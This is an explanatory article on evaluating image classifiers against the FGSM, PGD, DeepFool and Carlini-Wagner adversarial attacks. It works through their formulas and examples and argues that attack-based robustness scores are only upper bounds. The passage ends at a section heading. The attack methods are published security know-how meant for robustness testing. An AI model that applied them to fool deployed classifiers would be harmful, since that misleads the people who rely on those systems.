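# What results on the fast gradient, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks say about a model's real-world vulnerability

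## What does a robustness score based on attacks measure?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of object or e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier puts it in the wrong class. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning published by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, researchers showed in 2004 that such inputs could defeat linear spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to make them for neural networks.

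Researchers now usually measure a model's robustness by attacking it. A tester takes a set of inputs, runs one or more published attacks on each, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. Three attacks are often used. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of fixed size in the direction that most increases the model's error. DeepFool steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary between classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that causes an error. Testers also often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where FGSM takes one, as a stronger comparison.

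In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 98.63% of the 10,000 test images correctly, including a 7 that it recognised with a confidence of 0.9986. They then used FGSM to change each of that image's pixels by at most 0.15, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network classified the altered image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069.

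### Threat models, budgets and norms

How much this matters depends on who could have made the change and under what limits. A threat model specifies those limits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce the specific wrong answer the attacker chose. Often an attacker wants only one kind of error. For example, someone who writes malware wants a detector to classify it as harmless, and gains nothing if the detector blocks a harmless program.

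Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. Gradients show how the model's error changes as each input value changes. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or no access to the model at all. NIST also recognises grey-box attackers, who might know the architecture but not the parameters. Testers usually assume white-box access because they want to know the worst case, and because security engineers distrust any protection that depends on keeping the design secret. Carlini and colleagues point out that any model that resists a white-box attacker also resists a black-box attacker with the same goals and limits, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

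Capabilities need a number. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attack may make, and its meaning depends on how one measures a change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three usual measures, which mathematicians call norms:

- the ℓ0 norm counts how many values changed;
- the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared differences;
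- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value.

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.15 produces a perturbation of size 784 in ℓ0, 0.15 × √784 = 4.2 in ℓ2, and 0.15 in ℓ∞. Turning a single black pixel white produces a perturbation of size 1 in all three. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 therefore allows only the first of these changes, while an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows only the second. Carlini and Wagner write that no such norm matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one.

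### Why a failed attack proves so little

With a norm and a budget in place, robustness has an exact definition. Write f for the model, x for a test input, y for its correct class and D(x, x′) for the distance between x and a changed version x′. Two quantities are in common use:

- Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs for which f(x′) = y for every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε.
- The minimum distortion of an input is the smallest D(x, x′) for which f(x′) ≠ y. Papers usually report its mean or median over the test set.

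An input counts towards robust accuracy at ε exactly when its minimum distortion is larger than ε. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, define the attack success rate as the share of initially correct inputs on which the attack succeeds, whereas robust accuracy is a share of the whole test set. If a model with 80% clean accuracy loses half of its correct answers under attack, the attack success rate is 50% and the robust accuracy is 40%.

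Robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change to an image, and nobody can test them all. Random sampling can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attack is a directed search for such a failure. A successful search proves that the model gets at least one input within the budget wrong. If the search fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or the search may have missed thousands.

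Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because every input the attack breaks is breakable, but some of the inputs it fails to break may be breakable too. Measured distortion can also make the model look more robust than it is. If an attack finds an error at distance 2, the minimum distortion is at most 2, but a better attack might find an error at 0.5.

The MNIST network of Hummel and colleagues shows how much an attack-based score can overstate robustness. At a budget of 0.15, the network kept 60.20% accuracy under FGSM but 32.47% under PGD with 20 steps. At 0.20, the figures were 27.89% and 6.02%. The network's true robust accuracy at 0.15 is therefore at most 32.47%, and the FGSM result, though a correct record of how the network performed against FGSM, is nearly twice that. The true figure may be lower still, because PGD isn't guaranteed to find every successful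 perturbation. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports image experiments with a different, gradient-free attack, in which some models that would have passed as robust under the established attacks alone were "in fact quite non-robust".

Verification methods try to prove mathematically that no change within the budget alters the model's answer, and the share of inputs with such a proof is the certified accuracy. This is a lower bound on the true figure, because a verifier that uses approximations will fail to certify some inputs that are in fact robust, a shortfall that *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) sets out to reduce. The true figure lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy alongside accuracy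 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four stronger attacks, and notes that the second can never be lower than the first. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) labels its column of PGD results "Upper Bound". Verification papers routinely and correctly present accuracy under attack as an upper bound, but papers that only run attacks often call the same number robustness.

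Proving robustness takes so much computation that it has not replaced testing with attacks. The verification problem is NP-hard, as *SDP-CROWN* (2025) notes, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and the faster approximate methods give weak guarantees when the perturbation budget is large. A certificate also covers only the inputs that somebody has checked. Most models have only an attack-based upper bound on their robustness, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) treats finding attacks that need little computation and give reasonably tight bounds as a research goal in its own right.

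A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, but it is stronger evidence of robustness the more likely the attack was to find an adversarial example if one existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test the attack. The evaluator modifies the defended model so that adversarial examples certainly exist within the perturbation budget, then runs the original attack on the modified model. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure on the real model is not evidence of robustness. Few published scores come with such a check.

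Even if the attack were perfect, robust accuracy would still be an average over a test set. Jung and Szyller observe that a figure of 90% doesn't show how vulnerable the most easily attacked inputs are. To find out how bad this can be, they mislabelled 1% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, choosing images that seemed to lie near a class boundary. They then trained a model by adversarial training, a defence in which the model learns from attacked images. An ordinary attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of correctly classified images. Among the mislabelled images that the model had learned to classify wrongly, an attack with the same budget restored the right label in 91.10% of cases. The 91% figure doesn't estimate the danger to ordinary inputs, because the mislabelled images are not typical and it is presumably easier to push an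 image towards its true class than away from it. But the experiment does show that a model with a respectable average can be very fragile on a small group of inputs.

### Three inferences from one number

A robustness score supports a claim only about the attacks and inputs tested, under one norm and one budget. Anyone who cites it as evidence that a model is secure in use is usually making three further inferences, each of which needs its own support.

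A robustness score based on particular attacks may not hold against stronger attacks under the same threat model, because it is only an upper bound on the model's robustness. The score can be especially misleading when a defence happens to disable the search method that the tester used. Carlini and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which are designed against the specific defence with full knowledge of it, and they consider results from non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

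A model may withstand every change of up to 8/255 per pixel and still fail when somebody rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within an ℓp budget (ℓp is the general name for this family of norms) does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models. They think the reverse inference is much safer: a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. This is their judgement rather than a result, and it concerns whether attacks exist, not whether anyone can carry them out.

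The last step is from the laboratory to a deployed system. A white-box test gives the attacker the model's parameters and direct control of each pixel. An outsider may have neither, so a poor score could exaggerate the danger. But an outsider also need not stay within ε or use the inputs the tester chose. A laboratory score can therefore mislead in both directions, whereas the error in the upper-bound argument always makes the model look more robust than it is.

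### How people use such scores now

Researchers still score robustness with a handful of standard attacks. In *Testing the limits*, Zarras and colleagues (2025) ran FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on five small undefended networks and three image collections, running each attack five times on each network. A reviewer remarked that these models, datasets and attacks feature in almost every adversarial experiment (PeerJ, *Review History*, 2025). The table gives each network's clean accuracy on MNIST, in per cent, and the percentage points it lost under each attack.

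| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 | 68 | 33 | 91 | 11 |
| LeNet | 91 | 11 | 1 | 93 | 6 |
| Simple CNN | 96 | 84 | 86 | 72 | 86 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 | 8 | 3 | 96 | 17 |
| VGG11 | 96 | 4 | 15 | 93 | 2 |

(LeNet's loss under DeepFool exceeds its clean accuracy, so one of the two published figures must be slightly off.)

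The ranking of the five networks depends almost entirely on which column is used. VGG11 looks the most robust under Carlini-Wagner but has almost no robustness to DeepFool, while the simple CNN comes last in three columns and first in the fourth. Zarras and colleagues attribute VGG11's two-point loss under Carlini-Wagner to its deep architecture. But an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness. In its usual form, the Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and keeps looking for a change that works, and Carlini and Wagner reported success on every image they tried, on defended and undefended networks alike. If it leaves an undefended network at 94%, the search most likely stopped too early. Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that they used fixed attack settings and did not tune them to each model.

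DeepFool has no budget either, so what matters is how large a change it needed, but none of the study's six metrics measures that. Zarras and colleagues mention only that DeepFool's changes were easier for people to see. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask for the distortion, not the success rate, when an attack has no budget.

In a second recent case the score leads to a verdict. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, had AI agents audit models that predict breast cancer or death in intensive care. The audit yields a Security Posture Score out of 100:

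score = 100 × (0.35 × FGSM robustness + 0.25 × membership-inference resistance + 0.20 × calibration + 0.20 × boundary-attack resistance)

Membership inference is an attack on privacy, and calibration concerns whether predicted probabilities match real frequencies, so most of the formula's weight for altered inputs is on the FGSM term. This term equals 1 minus the fall in AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. A total of 80 or more gives the verdict "PRODUCTION", and less than 65 gives "NOT RECOMMENDED".

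One breast-cancer model, trained on FGSM-altered data, scored a perfect 1.0 on the FGSM term and 90.41 overall, which earned it the top verdict, "PRODUCTION". The model consists of decision trees, which have no usable gradient, so the audit computes the attack on a surrogate, a simple stand-in model fitted to 30% of the training data, and applies the resulting changes to the real model's inputs. Eniolade acknowledges that the model may resist the attack, or that the surrogate may have given useless directions, making the "attack" little more than noise. The audit's results don't establish which is true. The FGSM term supplies 35 of the 90.41 points, so the model would lose the top verdict if the term's true value were below about 0.70. At zero, the model would score 55.41 and fall into the lowest class.

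Two of the three AI agents in the study completed every audit they attempted, and all 54 runs together cost about $47. Scores of this kind are becoming very cheap to produce. But the study graded the agents on whether they matched a reference value, so their success doesn't show whether that value measures security.

### What official guidance asks for

The NIST taxonomy, which is voluntary guidance, lists FGSM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD as notable white-box attacks but does not recommend them as a test. It describes the field's history of defences that seemed effective against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and calls for evaluation with "strong adaptive attacks". It also cites Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 published defences and argued against relying on well-known attacks alone.

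The international series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of statistical and formal assessment methods. According to the introduction to the second part (ISO, 2023), statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. This distinction is similar to the one between testing a model with attacks and proving that it is robust.

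The third part, which ISO (2025) circulated for comment as a draft dated 8 December 2025, names particular attacks. Its two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness proposes the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, and lists FGSM and PGD among the methods that "can be used" to create the perturbation. The clause does not mention DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, or call for adaptive attacks. A developer could satisfy its wording with FGSM alone, which is the one use of FGSM that Carlini and colleagues expressly rule out.

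## How do the three attacks work?

FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use a model's gradients, but they solve two different problems. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) divides attacks into bounded-norm and minimum-norm. Bounded-norm attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, set a limit on the size of the change to the input and search for an error within it. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, set no limit and search for the smallest change that causes an error.

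A classifier with only two pixels is enough to follow all four attacks by hand. Let its score be

s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.2

with class A where the score is positive and class B where it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.5) has a score of 1.8 − 2.0 + 1.2 = 1, so the model puts it in class A. An attacker who wants class B has to bring the score down by 1. The gradient of the score is (3, −4) everywhere: raising the first pixel raises the score by 3 per unit, and raising the second lowers it by 4 per unit.

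### The fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct class y a low probability on input x. FGSM holds the parameters still and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

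In the fast gradient attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by a fixed amount ε in that direction.

In the two-pixel example, the usual loss for a two-class model is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its gradient at the input is about (−0.81, 1.08), with signs (−1, +1). FGSM therefore lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by ε, which changes the score to 1 − 3ε − 4ε = 1 − 7ε. The attack succeeds when ε exceeds 1/7, or about 0.143, so it fails at ε = 0.1, where the score is 0.3, and succeeds at ε = 0.2, where the score is −0.4.

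On any linear two-class model, FGSM finds the best possible attack within its ℓ∞ budget, because it moves every pixel as far as the budget allows in the direction that lowers the correct class's score. Goodfellow and his co-authors illustrated this with logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

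Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM to support an argument about why adversarial examples exist. FGSM changes each input by at most ε, but in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, these changes together shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs. For an image of 784 pixels with an average weight size of 0.1, an ε of 0.25 can shift the score by 19.6. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and cited the success of such a simple attack as evidence. At ε = 0.25, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

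FGSM was also attractive because it was fast. It needs one backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that ordinary training performs at every step. Earlier training on adversarial examples required a slow optimisation for each one, whereas FGSM could produce fresh examples continually as the network changed. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network this way, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Neither purpose required the attack to find every error within the budget, or the smallest change that would cause one.

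### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones. After each step, their "basic iterative method" clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by 1 per step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and took 10 steps when ε was 8 and 20 steps when it was 16.

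Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this as a case of projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation method. Each step of PGD is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. With an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the same pixel-by-pixel clipping. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and testers often run it several times from different starts. The random start is the only real difference from the basic iterative method, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so running both adds little to a test.

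With a budget of 0.15 and steps of 0.05, PGD started from the original input lowers the two-pixel score from 1 to 0.65, then 0.30, then −0.05. FGSM reaches the same point in one step. A linear model's gradient is the same everywhere, so recomputing it at each step doesn't help.

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to define what a robust model should be. They wanted parameters that minimise the largest loss any permitted change δ can cause, averaged over the data:

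minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

An attack tries to solve the inner problem, maximizing the loss, and adversarial training tries to solve the outer one. A network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so the inner problem could have been intractable. To find out, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended on many peaks that were far apart but almost equal in height. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

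They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist. The agreement between 100,000 runs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because every run followed the same loss and the same kind of gradient, so a problem that makes one run miss a higher peak could affect them all. Even so, the conjecture helped to make PGD the usual test. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. PGD needs one backpropagation per step from each start, so 20 steps from 10 starts take 200 backpropagations per image, against one for FGSM.

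### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure how far an input lies from the nearest input that the model misclassifies, quickly enough for large image collections. FGSM was fast but estimated that distance only roughly, and the existing optimisation method was too slow.

They started from the case with an exact answer. The boundary of a linear two-class model is flat, and the shortest way to a flat boundary is straight towards it at a right angle. The change that gets there is

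r = −s(x) / ‖∇s(x)‖₂² · ∇s(x)

and its length is the score divided by the length of the gradient. In the two-pixel example the gradient (3, −4) has length 5, so r = −(1/25) × (3, −4) = (−0.12, 0.16). This change has an ℓ2 length of 1/5 = 0.2 and brings the score to exactly 0.

A real network isn't linear, so DeepFool repeats the calculation:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current point.
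2. Replace the network with the linear model that has this score and gradient, and move to the boundary of that linear model.
3. If the real network now gives a different class, stop. Otherwise go back to the first step from the new point.

The result often lies right on the boundary, so the attack ends by multiplying the whole change by 1.02 to push it across. In the example, the final distance is 0.204.

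With more than two classes, DeepFool moves toward the nearest boundary. To find it, DeepFool divides the gap between the current class's score and each rival's score by the length of that gap's gradient, then picks the rival with the smallest result. This may be a class other than the runner-up. A rival that trails by 2 with a gradient of length 10 is 0.2 away, while one that trails by 1 with a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away.

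DeepFool also has an ℓ∞ version, which divides by the sum of the gradient's absolute values and moves every pixel by the same amount. In the two-pixel example, that amount is 1/(3 + 4) = 1/7. FGSM begins to succeed at this budget but does not compute it, because the tester has to choose ε in advance.

Each DeepFool step needs a gradient for every class under consideration, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors found that fewer than three steps were usually enough. On GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, DeepFool took 800 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 80. On a small MNIST network, DeepFool took 110 milliseconds and FGSM took 20, while the older optimisation method took more than 4 seconds. They described DeepFool as greedy, meaning it takes the best step available at each point, and said it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change.

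### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner developed their attack to break defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop earlier attacks. Their attack uses far more computation to get closer to the true minimum distortion. It targets a chosen class, written t. To find the nearest error of any kind, a tester can attack every wrong class in turn and keep the closest result.

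The problem is to minimise the distance to the original image, subject to the model answering t and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. A class label is a poor thing to optimise, because it stays constant over large regions and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner replaced the requirement with a penalty computed from the logits Z, the raw class scores that the network produces before it turns them into probabilities:

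minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′)

g(x′) = max( largest logit among the other classes − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

When the confidence parameter κ is zero, g is positive as long as some other class scores higher than class t, and it drops to zero once t's score matches the highest of the others. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching class t relative to staying close to the original.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties, and the best gave distances about a third as long as the worst. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had most often recommended and which networks ordinarily minimise in training. They traced the problem to the step that turns logits into probabilities. When a model is confident, small changes to the image hardly affect the probabilities, so a penalty based on them has almost no slope at the start and becomes steep near the boundary. They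 measured an average slope of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary, where the search moves towards the target class without doing much to keep the distance small. Logits change at a much steadier rate, so a single value of c can work throughout.

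The limits on pixel values needed another device. Clipping pixels after each step can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the formula can leave the search stuck on a flat spot. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

x′ = ½(tanh(u) + 1)

and let the optimiser adjust u. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1 whatever value u takes. In the example, the pixel 0.6 corresponds to u = 0.203 and the pixel 0.5 to u = 0. The optimiser can then search without any limits at all.

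The full procedure is:

1. Choose a target class and a starting value for c.
2. Run an optimiser on u for thousands of steps. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which is also common in training networks.
3. If the search reached the target class, try a smaller c. If it didn't, try a larger one.
4. Repeat, and return the closest successful image from the whole search.

The two-pixel example shows why the attack must search over c. Since class B's logit trails class A's by the score s, the attack minimises ‖r‖₂² + c · max(s, 0). For small c, the best change is r = −(c/2) × (3, −4), which leaves a score of 1 − 12.5c. With c = 0.04 the score is still 0.5, so the attack fails even though the optimiser has found the minimum. In theory, every c from 0.08 upwards gives the same best change, (−0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2 and matches DeepFool's answer before its final push. In practice, Carlini and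 Wagner found on MNIST that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger changes.

With κ above zero, the penalty keeps falling after class t has tied for the highest score, until t leads by κ. The model then misclassifies the image with more confidence, but the change to the image is larger. In the two-pixel example, setting κ = 1 means the score has to reach −1 instead of 0, which doubles the distance to 0.4. Attackers raise κ when they want examples that other models are also more likely to misclassify. A distance measured with a positive κ is longer than the minimum distortion, so it should be reported together with κ. Carlini and Wagner measured distances with κ = 0.

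Carlini and Wagner also described versions for the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ0 version runs the ℓ2 attack, finds the pixel that contributes least to the result, fixes it at its original value and repeats the process until the attack no longer succeeds with the remaining pixels. For ℓ∞, minimising the largest change directly works badly because the penalty reduces only one pixel's change at a time. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fell below it.

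Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding can undo an attack that makes only tiny changes. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and, where necessary, adjusted pixels one at a time until the model misclassified the image again, so their success rates refer to images that can be saved in a file.

The Carlini-Wagner attacks need a lot of computation. When comparing penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 optimiser steps each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target class. They estimated that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, although none took more than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker who needs only one successful image, but the time adds up for someone testing 10,000.

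### Why curvature separates them

On the linear model, each attack finds the smallest successful change in its own norm, so nothing slower than DeepFool would be needed if networks were linear. The FGSM change at ε = 1/7 has an ℓ2 length of 0.202, slightly above the minimum of 0.2. The DeepFool change moves one pixel by 0.16, slightly above the ℓ∞ minimum of 0.143.

The gradient of a real network changes from point to point. The simplest way to see the consequences is to bend the two-pixel classifier by adding a curved term:

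s(x) = 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1.2 + 20(x₁ − 0.6)²

At the original input (0.6, 0.5), the score is still 1 and the gradient is still (3, −4), so FGSM computes the same change as before. The table gives the smallest successful budget or distance for each attack, assuming PGD takes small enough steps and leaving out DeepFool's final 2% push.

| Attack | Norm | Linear classifier | Curved classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
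| FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.143 | never succeeds |
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 0.143 | 0.222 |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 0.200 | 0.242 |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ2 | 0.200 | 0.230 |

FGSM fails here because it uses only the gradient at the starting point, which doesn't predict how the score changes further away. Lowering the first pixel reduces the score at first, but beyond 0.075 it raises the score again. Under FGSM the score is 1 − 7ε + 20ε², which has a minimum of about 0.39. An FGSM test would therefore show perfect robustness at every budget, although adversarial examples exist from 0.222 upwards. With a budget of 0.25 and steps of 0.05, PGD finds one on its fifth step, because it recomputes the gradient at each step and so does not keep lowering the first pixel.

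DeepFool crosses the boundary, but not at the nearest point. Its first step is (−0.12, 0.16), as before, which now leaves a score of 0.288. Two more steps bring the total change to (−0.092, 0.223), while the nearest point on the boundary is at (−0.052, 0.225). Each DeepFool step is the shortest from the current point, and the later steps only partly undo the first step's excessive change to the first pixel. The Carlini-Wagner objective measures distance from the original image throughout, so it favours moving the first pixel back towards its original value.

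Similar failures occur on real networks. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an image classifier, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε. Accuracy then stayed about the same until ε reached 32 on the 255-point scale, and approached zero only at 128, when people couldn't recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method caused more errors at every ε below 48. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise found that on some datasets FGSM left some images correctly classified however large they made ε.

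Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool more directly by measuring the angle between its changes and the perpendicular to the boundary. The shortest path to a boundary meets it at a right angle, so the cosine of this angle should be 1. In the curved two-pixel example, DeepFool's cosine is 0.84. On CIFAR-10, they measured 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for WRN-28-10, which are larger and more modern. DeepFool also tended to overshoot. On ResNet-18, they could typically shrink its changes by about a tenth before the images stopped fooling the network.

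Adding a step that corrects the direction after each DeepFool run raised the cosine on ResNet-18 to 0.72. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, it reduced the median distance from 0.15 to 0.10. This is good evidence that a wrong direction accounts for much of DeepFool's error. The correction also took little computation, needing 32 gradient computations per image where plain DeepFool needed 14. The Carlini-Wagner attack handles curvature by using far more computation. On WRN-28-10, it found a median distance of 0.12 with 90,000 gradient computations, while DeepFool found 0.26 with 14.

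### The original comparisons

In their first paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and reported that DeepFool's changes were about five times smaller. On LeNet with MNIST, the average change was 0.20 of the image's ℓ2 length for DeepFool and 1.0 for FGSM. But FGSM works in ℓ∞, so measuring it in ℓ2 puts it at a disadvantage. When they repeated the comparison in ℓ∞, the figures were 0.10 and 0.26, a ratio of 2.6. They also gave FGSM a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, whereas DeepFool found a separate distance for each image. FGSM would have compared somewhat better with a separate ε for each image.

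Carlini and Wagner removed this last handicap in their 2016–17 comparison by searching for the smallest ε at which FGSM worked on each image. They counted a failure only if no ε worked. They used 1,000 images from each of three datasets. The upper half of the table shows the mean ℓ2 distance to the nearest wrong class, and the lower half shows the share of images on which each attack could reach a randomly chosen wrong class. Their comparison includes no targeted form of DeepFool, so it appears only in the upper half.

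| Measure | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ℓ2 distance, any wrong class | Carlini-Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Success rate, random wrong class | Carlini-Wagner (ℓ∞) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| | FGSM | 42% | 51% | 2% |

DeepFool's average distances were 1.6 times as long as Carlini-Wagner's on MNIST, five times on CIFAR-10 and nearly three times on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate, and an image it already misclassifies needs no change, so distances of zero probably lower both CIFAR-10 averages.

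FGSM had poor success rates only in targeted attacks. When any wrong class counted as a success, it succeeded on 99% to 100% of images. A single fixed direction usually leads out of the correct class if followed far enough, but with 1,000 classes it seldom leads into one particular other class. The iterative version, which uses the same signs and norm, succeeded almost every time, so the failures must come from taking only a single step. FGSM's mean distances in this comparison also make it look better than it is, because they cover only successful attacks. Its average of 0.26 for random targets on MNIST excludes the 58% of images on which it failed.

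Carlini and Wagner wrote that their attacks found closer adversarial examples than earlier ones for every norm and dataset, but their figures contain an exception. For the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, their attack needed an ℓ∞ change of 0.0092, compared with 0.0078 for the iterative gradient sign method. All of these results come from particular implementations on networks that are now about ten years old, and later comparisons rank some of the attacks differently.

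### Accuracy at a budget, or a distance

FGSM and PGD show whether the attack succeeds on each image at the chosen ε, and a tester combines these results into an accuracy at that ε. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner return a distance for each image, so an accuracy under either attack means little without a stated cut-off distance.

Papers do mix the two. Podder and Ghosh (2024), in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, list a network's accuracy in a single row as 0.10 under FGSM, 0.01 under DeepFool and 0.977 under Carlini-Wagner. The last figure most likely means that the attack's search failed, as with the VGG11 network that Zarras and colleagues tested, and not that Carlini-Wagner is the weakest attack or that the network resists it. The Carlini-Wagner images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 13.4, compared with 22.5 for the FGSM images, and a lower ratio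 means a larger change. Carlini-Wagner had therefore altered the images more than FGSM did, yet the network still classified nearly all of them correctly.

Even when every attack works perfectly, mean minimum distortion and accuracy at a fixed budget can disagree about which model is better. Suppose that five images have minimum distortions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.8 on one model, and that all five have a minimum distortion of 0.4 on another. The first model has the larger mean, 0.6 against 0.4. But at a budget of 0.25, the first model has 60% accuracy and the second has 100%. At a budget of 0.5, the first model is better again, with 40% accuracy against 0%.

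Plotting accuracy against budget avoids the problem. Carlini and colleagues recommend this curve and explain how to get it from either kind of attack. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in a single run, because the accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds that budget. With a bounded attack, the tester repeats the attack at many budgets or searches for the smallest successful ε on each image.

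The curves are comparable only if they use the same norm, and FGSM results are usually in ℓ∞ while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results are usually in ℓ2. No formula converts one into the other. If an image with n values has a minimum distortion of d in ℓ2, its minimum in ℓ∞ can be anywhere between d/√n and d. In the two-pixel example this range is narrow, from 0.141 to 0.2, and the true minimum is 0.143. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a minimum distortion of 0.5 in ℓ2 gives a range of 0.009 to 0.5 in ℓ∞. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or 0.031, falls inside that range, so the ℓ2 distance isn't enough to tell whether the image would survive an ℓ∞ attack at that budget.

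## When can a model resist these attacks and still be easy to fool?

If a model's gradients vanish or point the wrong way, FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack can all fail even when there are adversarial examples close to the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. The curved two-pixel classifier, which defeated FGSM but not PGD, was a mild case. Several published defences have masked gradients far more thoroughly, accidentally or deliberately, and scored high on robustness as a result.

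### Defensive distillation

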